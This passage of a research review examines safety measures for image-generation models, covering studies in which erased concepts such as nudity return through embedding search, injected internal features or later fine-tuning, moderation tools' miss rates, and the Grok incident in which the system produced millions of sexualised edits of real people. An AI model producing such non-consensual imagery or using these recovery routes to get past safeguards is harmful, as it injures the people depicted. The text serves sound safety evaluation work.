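Violence is a much broader target than a celebrity or a breed of dog. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested methods on pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity all at once. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 74.2% of the violent prompts. Three methods that edit the model's weights directly lowered that share to between 20.0% and 37.5%, depending on the method. Methods that fine-tune the network generally did better across several categories, but some of them damaged the model. MACE, one of the strongest, lowered the score for how well images matched harmless captions from 31.0 to 25.1, the largest drop among the nine safeguards tested.

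The standard tests of concept removal may be too easy, because they typically use prompts that name the removed concept and count how often it appears. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a model with "vehicle" removed shouldn't draw a car or a small red car either, and that the usual tests never check this. *EMMA* (2025), a broader set of tests, found that none of five leading methods fully eliminated a concept. Concepts often came back when the prompt described them without naming them. Removal also made the models worse at drawing similar-looking things, and in some cases it risked strengthening gender and ethnic biases.

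This is the most relevant weakness for passive exploitation, because describing a thing without naming it takes no technical skill. A method that only breaks the link between one word and one kind of picture leaves that picture linked to all the other words that describe it.

### Deleted or only suppressed?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible effects of removing a concept from a model. Removal might redirect the network, so that the prompt no longer leads to the concept although the network could still draw it, or it might destroy the concept, so that the network is unlikely to draw it whatever the input.

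They used seven methods to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, testing each method on ten objects and three art styles. They then tried to bring each concept back by searching automatically for prompt text that would produce it, and by searching more freely over word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the text encoder. They also had the original model complete the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the altered model finish the picture. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the removed concept. The last column gives the same measure for unrelated concepts, which the model should still be able to draw.

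| Method | Ordinary prompt | Search over prompt text | Search over word embeddings | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
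| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but their results differ in the other tests. Under the freer search, a model altered with UCE, which solves an equation for new cross-attention weights, still drew the concept 71% of the time. That is close to the 78% that the unaltered model scored on the same concepts in a different test. ESD-x, which fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, did little better. Models altered by either method could clearly still draw the concept.

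Gradient ascent, which trains the network to get worse at a targeted concept, seems to have destroyed that concept. But models altered this way also did badly on unrelated concepts, so some of their resistance may come from general damage.

The freer search can produce embeddings that match no real word, so a user with only a text box can't use its results. The column for prompt text is closer to passive exploitation, and its figures are much lower, between 4% and 27%. RECE's figures, for example, are 7% for prompt text and 58% for the freer search. A model can fully retain a concept and still rarely generate it for a user who controls only the prompt text.

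The pictures begun by the original model are weaker evidence, because after ten steps they may already contain a rough outline of the concept, which the altered model could fill in with general skills.

None of the 13 concepts that Lu and colleagues tested was unsafe, and they leave abstract ideas such as violence to later work. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six removal methods on 13 concepts, including nudity, without changing the weights or the prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates another network's internal signals into features, to find features that responded to the concept in the original model but responded less after removal. They then added the original model's values for a few dozen of these features while the altered model was generating a picture.

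The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated nudity in 91% of the test cases. The removal methods had suppressed it in all of these cases, but adding the signal brought it back in 48% to 77% of them, depending on the method. Adding signals of the same size to randomly chosen features brought it back in 0% to 6%. Everyday objects such as bicycles and trucks also tended to return. Monet's style never returned, and most of the other styles and copyrighted characters did so only occasionally.

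Shi and colleagues caution that the added signal comes from the original model, so it carries information about nudity, and the altered model may be building the picture partly from that information. Even so, the rest of the altered network can still turn such a signal into a nude figure. The rates also somewhat overstate the test's success, because the researchers ran two versions of it and their table gives the better result for each case. Some of the recovered images showed only textures or parts of the concept.

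The failure to recover Monet's style doesn't prove that removal deleted it either. A different signal, or a stronger one, might have worked.

### What later fine-tuning brings back

People often fine-tune open models to add a favourite character or drawing style. Li and colleagues found that a concept removed from a model could return after they fine-tuned the model on unrelated subjects with three popular methods.

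Li and colleagues trace the return of removed concepts after fine-tuning to attention heads, small units that work in parallel inside the network's attention layers. Some heads barely change during fine-tuning. After a model with a removed concept was fine-tuned, the output of these stable heads was closer to the original model's than the output of other heads was. Li and colleagues conclude that removal shouldn't rely on changes to the stable heads, because fine-tuning tends to undo those changes. Their method changes only other parts of the network, and they report that it resists recovery better than earlier methods.

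This is evidence for suppression, since pictures of unrelated subjects can't teach a model a concept it has lost, but it isn't conclusive. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on harmless pictures also made the model trained without any flagged images less safe, and that model had no removed concept to recover. For a broad category such as violence, some of the increase after fine-tuning could come from a general change in how the model draws. For something as specific as one character or one kind of object, recovery of a suppressed concept is the more likely explanation.

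## Evidence from deployed services and incidents

Researchers usually study models they can download and run as often as they like, with the filters off, but many people use text-to-image models through a company's website or app. Unlike laboratory tests, evidence from these services can show harm to real people, but it is much less useful for identifying the cause.

Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data. The company can also change its filters without changing the model, so a service may refuse a prompt that it accepted a few days earlier. Outsiders can't calculate the rate of unsafe outputs from a count of unsafe images, because they don't see the requests that the service refused. A thousand unsafe images could come from 2,000 attempts (50%) or from two million (0.05%). The public also mostly hears about images that someone posted or complained about.

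Developers could answer some of these questions from their own records, but a published safety score can be hard to use. Black Forest Labs advertises cutting vulnerabilities by at least 77%, which would bring an unsafe output rate of 80% down to 18%, or a rate of 20% down to 5%. To compare this figure with another company's, a reader would need the starting rate, the prompts and the classifier. The figure also describes work done after training, so it isn't evidence about the training data.

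### Five models and 1,500 labelled images

A service can check its images with moderation tools from other companies. In October 2026, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* tested three of these tools on human-labelled images. The researchers generated the images with open models and switched off the external filters, so the study didn't test a live service.

A language model rewrote captions from news photographs as openly harmful prompts of five kinds. The prompts were not tailored to any particular image model. Three of the five image models were standard releases. The other two, Juggernaut-XL and AbsoluteReality, are community fine-tunes of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, marketed as able to produce sexual content.

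Eight annotators rated 50 images per model for each kind of prompt, and 50 more from the original captions. Every image got at least four ratings, on a scale from "no" to "extreme". The table gives the percentage of images that showed the kind of harm the prompt asked for. The last column leaves out images rated only "mild".

| Prompts | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SDXL | Juggernaut-XL | AbsoluteReality | All models | All models, without mild cases |
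|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 94 | 98 | 74 | 96 | 84 | 89.2 | 85.2 |
| Sexual | 66 | 36 | 32 | 50 | 54 | 47.6 | 38.4 |
| Hate | 62 | 70 | 28 | 36 | 32 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Stereotypes | 36 | 66 | 34 | 40 | 46 | 43.6 | 32.0 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 58 | 22 | 28 | 4 | 34.5 | 22.9 |

The original captions rarely led to harmful images, with at most 3.2% in any category. The annotators agreed closely about sex, violence and self-harm (kappa of at least 0.80) and less closely about hate and stereotypes (about 0.6). All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, which matters most for judgments of hate and stereotypes.

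FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced about twice as many hateful images, and at least twice as many self-harm images, as the other three models, which are older or based on older ones. This fits the trend Friedrich and colleagues found across 17 models, in which hate and self-harm rose fastest. These results are useful support because they come from human judgements, while the trend came from a classifier.

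The effect of fine-tuning is less clear. The paper concludes that the community models are especially prone to sexual images, but the annotators found more of these from FLUX.1-dev than from either community model. Juggernaut-XL is the only community model whose parent, SDXL, was also tested. It produced 25 sexual images out of 50, compared with SDXL's 16, a gap that could be due to chance.

### What the moderation tools missed

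In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful images that the tool caught, and the second is the percentage of its flagged images that were harmful.

| Category | OpenAI's Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6 / 93.4 | 63.4 / 93.7 | 37.2 / 59.3 |
| Sexual | 30.4 / 98.2 | 70.7 / 64.7 | 20.1 / 10.0 |
| Self-harm | 14.9 / 93.3 | 64.9 / 17.5 | 58.5 / 9.4 |
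| Hate | 4.3 / 3.5 | 6.8 / 100 | 56.0 / 22.4 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 | 31.7 / 9.9 |

OpenAI's tool missed about 70% of the sexual images, although Leng and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels 89.2% of the time. The agreement rate also counts safe images, and only about 12% of the 1,500 images were sexual, so the tool could miss 70% of those and still match the human labels on about 91% of all images.

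The tool's misses on sexual and self-harm images are partly due to the study's cut-off score of 0.5. Given one image that shows self-harm and one that doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 95% of the time. A service that used a lower cut-off would catch more of these images but also raise more false alarms. Changing the cut-off would not help with stereotypes, where all three tools did no better than chance. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for hate or stereotypes, so the researchers used each tool's highest score in any category.

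The OpenAI tool also ranked the models differently from the annotators. Across all the images from sexual prompts, it flagged 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's but only 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's. The annotators' rates were 54% and 66%, which suggests that the tool caught about 85% of AbsoluteReality's sexual images and 16% of FLUX.1-dev's. These estimates are rough because the annotators saw only a sample. But a classifier whose miss rate varies this much between models can rank them in the wrong order, and the paper's conclusion about community models seems to rest partly on these flags.

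The study also tested programs that detect AI-generated images. One of them, SPAI, was trained on pictures without explicit content. On average, it gave safe images an 87.6% probability of being AI-generated and the most extreme images 79.9%. A version trained further on social media images, some of them explicit, gave safe images 81.4% and the most extreme ones 97.3%. Removing explicit pictures from a detector's training data can therefore make it worse at detecting the most extreme images, where detection matters most.

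### The Grok images

The best-documented incident involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. A new feature let users alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the surge in these images to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. X first restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the restrictions the following week.

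The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up, that gives about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is less precise, because sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from pictures adds more uncertainty.

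The centre defined sexualized images broadly, including people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Two other counts support the overall scale. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. About 81% of those people appeared to be women, which works out at roughly 43% of the images, close to the newspaper's figure.

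These percentages describe the images that Grok made, so they don't show how often it refused a request.

### Editing or generation?

The three-million estimate also mixes edited photographs with pictures generated from text. The centre couldn't separate the two because it didn't look at the prompts or the original photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

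Two later accounts dropped that caveat. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes all three million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images of children "child sexual abuse material". Some may well be, but the count includes swimwear, so it can't establish how many were illegal. Official figures don't show this either, because most of the AI-related reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2025 concerned Amazon's training data.

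The users' requests suggest that editing was a large part of the problem. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small, and its makeup depends on how the researcher found the posts. AI Forensics describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked for sexualised or degrading versions. A few of the sexualised images showed children who looked younger than five.

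Editing a photograph falls outside the strict definition of passive exploitation, because the user supplies a picture as well as a prompt. The photograph provides the face and often the pose, and the model fills in the rest. For a bikini picture, the rest is swimwear and skin, which a model could learn from ordinary holiday photographs. Removing all the pornography from Grok's training data therefore probably wouldn't have stopped these images. They were harmful because they showed real people who hadn't agreed to them, which cleaner training data doesn't change.

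AI Forensics also found Nazi and Islamic State material among Grok's images. Some of it may have been generated from text alone, which would make it more relevant to passive exploitation. But one user asked Grok to put a person from a posted photograph in a Nazi uniform, so some of this material came from editing too.

Users reached Grok only as a service, so they couldn't fine-tune it themselves. Outsiders don't know how xAI tuned it.

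### After the restrictions

Nine Reuters reporters tested the new restrictions placed on Grok in January. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had called the restrictions "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok.

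This test has a known number of attempts, unlike the counts of public images, and it shows that the safeguards failed badly on these requests. But the test covered photo editing, and it can't show what Grok would draw from text or what data its model was trained on.

The European Commission announced an investigation into X on 26 January. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation. Vergnolle treats the Commission's case as a test of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

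### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the EU's AI Act to ban nudification apps. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images.

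The first part is much narrower than the word "nudification" suggests. It applies only if the picture shows uncovered intimate parts or explicit activity, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult. This ban might not cover many of the three million Grok images, though other laws could still apply. It also leaves out invented adults, gore and hate propaganda, which make up much of what researchers count as unsafe.

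The AI Act ban is "conditional", as ComplexDiscovery (2026) puts it. A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make the banned material. A general-purpose system is also banned if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

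The ban therefore mainly governs what providers release and how people use those releases. The law's explanatory notes say the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, so a model that can draw nudity remains legal if the safeguards around it are good enough.

The law does not require clean training data, but it names training as one of the things that can make a banned output foreseeable. The notes list data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and filters. Data cleaning alone would probably not be enough, because the law calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and the filtering that Creţu and colleagues tested barely slowed down a persistent user.

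The law doesn't settle whether deleting the filter from a downloaded open model counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't, a developer who releases a model openly may need safeguards inside the weights, though the notes allow for differences in how developers release their systems, including open-source releases. The Commission's guidelines may clarify this. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

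### Legal limits on testing

Testing for intimate pictures of adults is fairly simple because the ban doesn't apply when the person depicted has explicitly consented. Volunteers can use their own photographs, as the Reuters reporters did.

No one can give that consent for child sexual abuse material, and researchers who generate it may be committing a crime whatever their purpose, so Creţu and colleagues tested a harmless stand-in. The EU ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a lawful reason for the act. According to the explanatory notes, this includes legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. But the defence depends on national law, so the same test could be lawful in one EU country and a crime in another.

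The ban also calls for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing such material. A developer without a legal defence can't demonstrate this by trying to generate the material. It can check whether the service refuses written requests, or whether the model combines harmless subjects it learned separately, but neither test directly measures how often the model would produce an abuse image.
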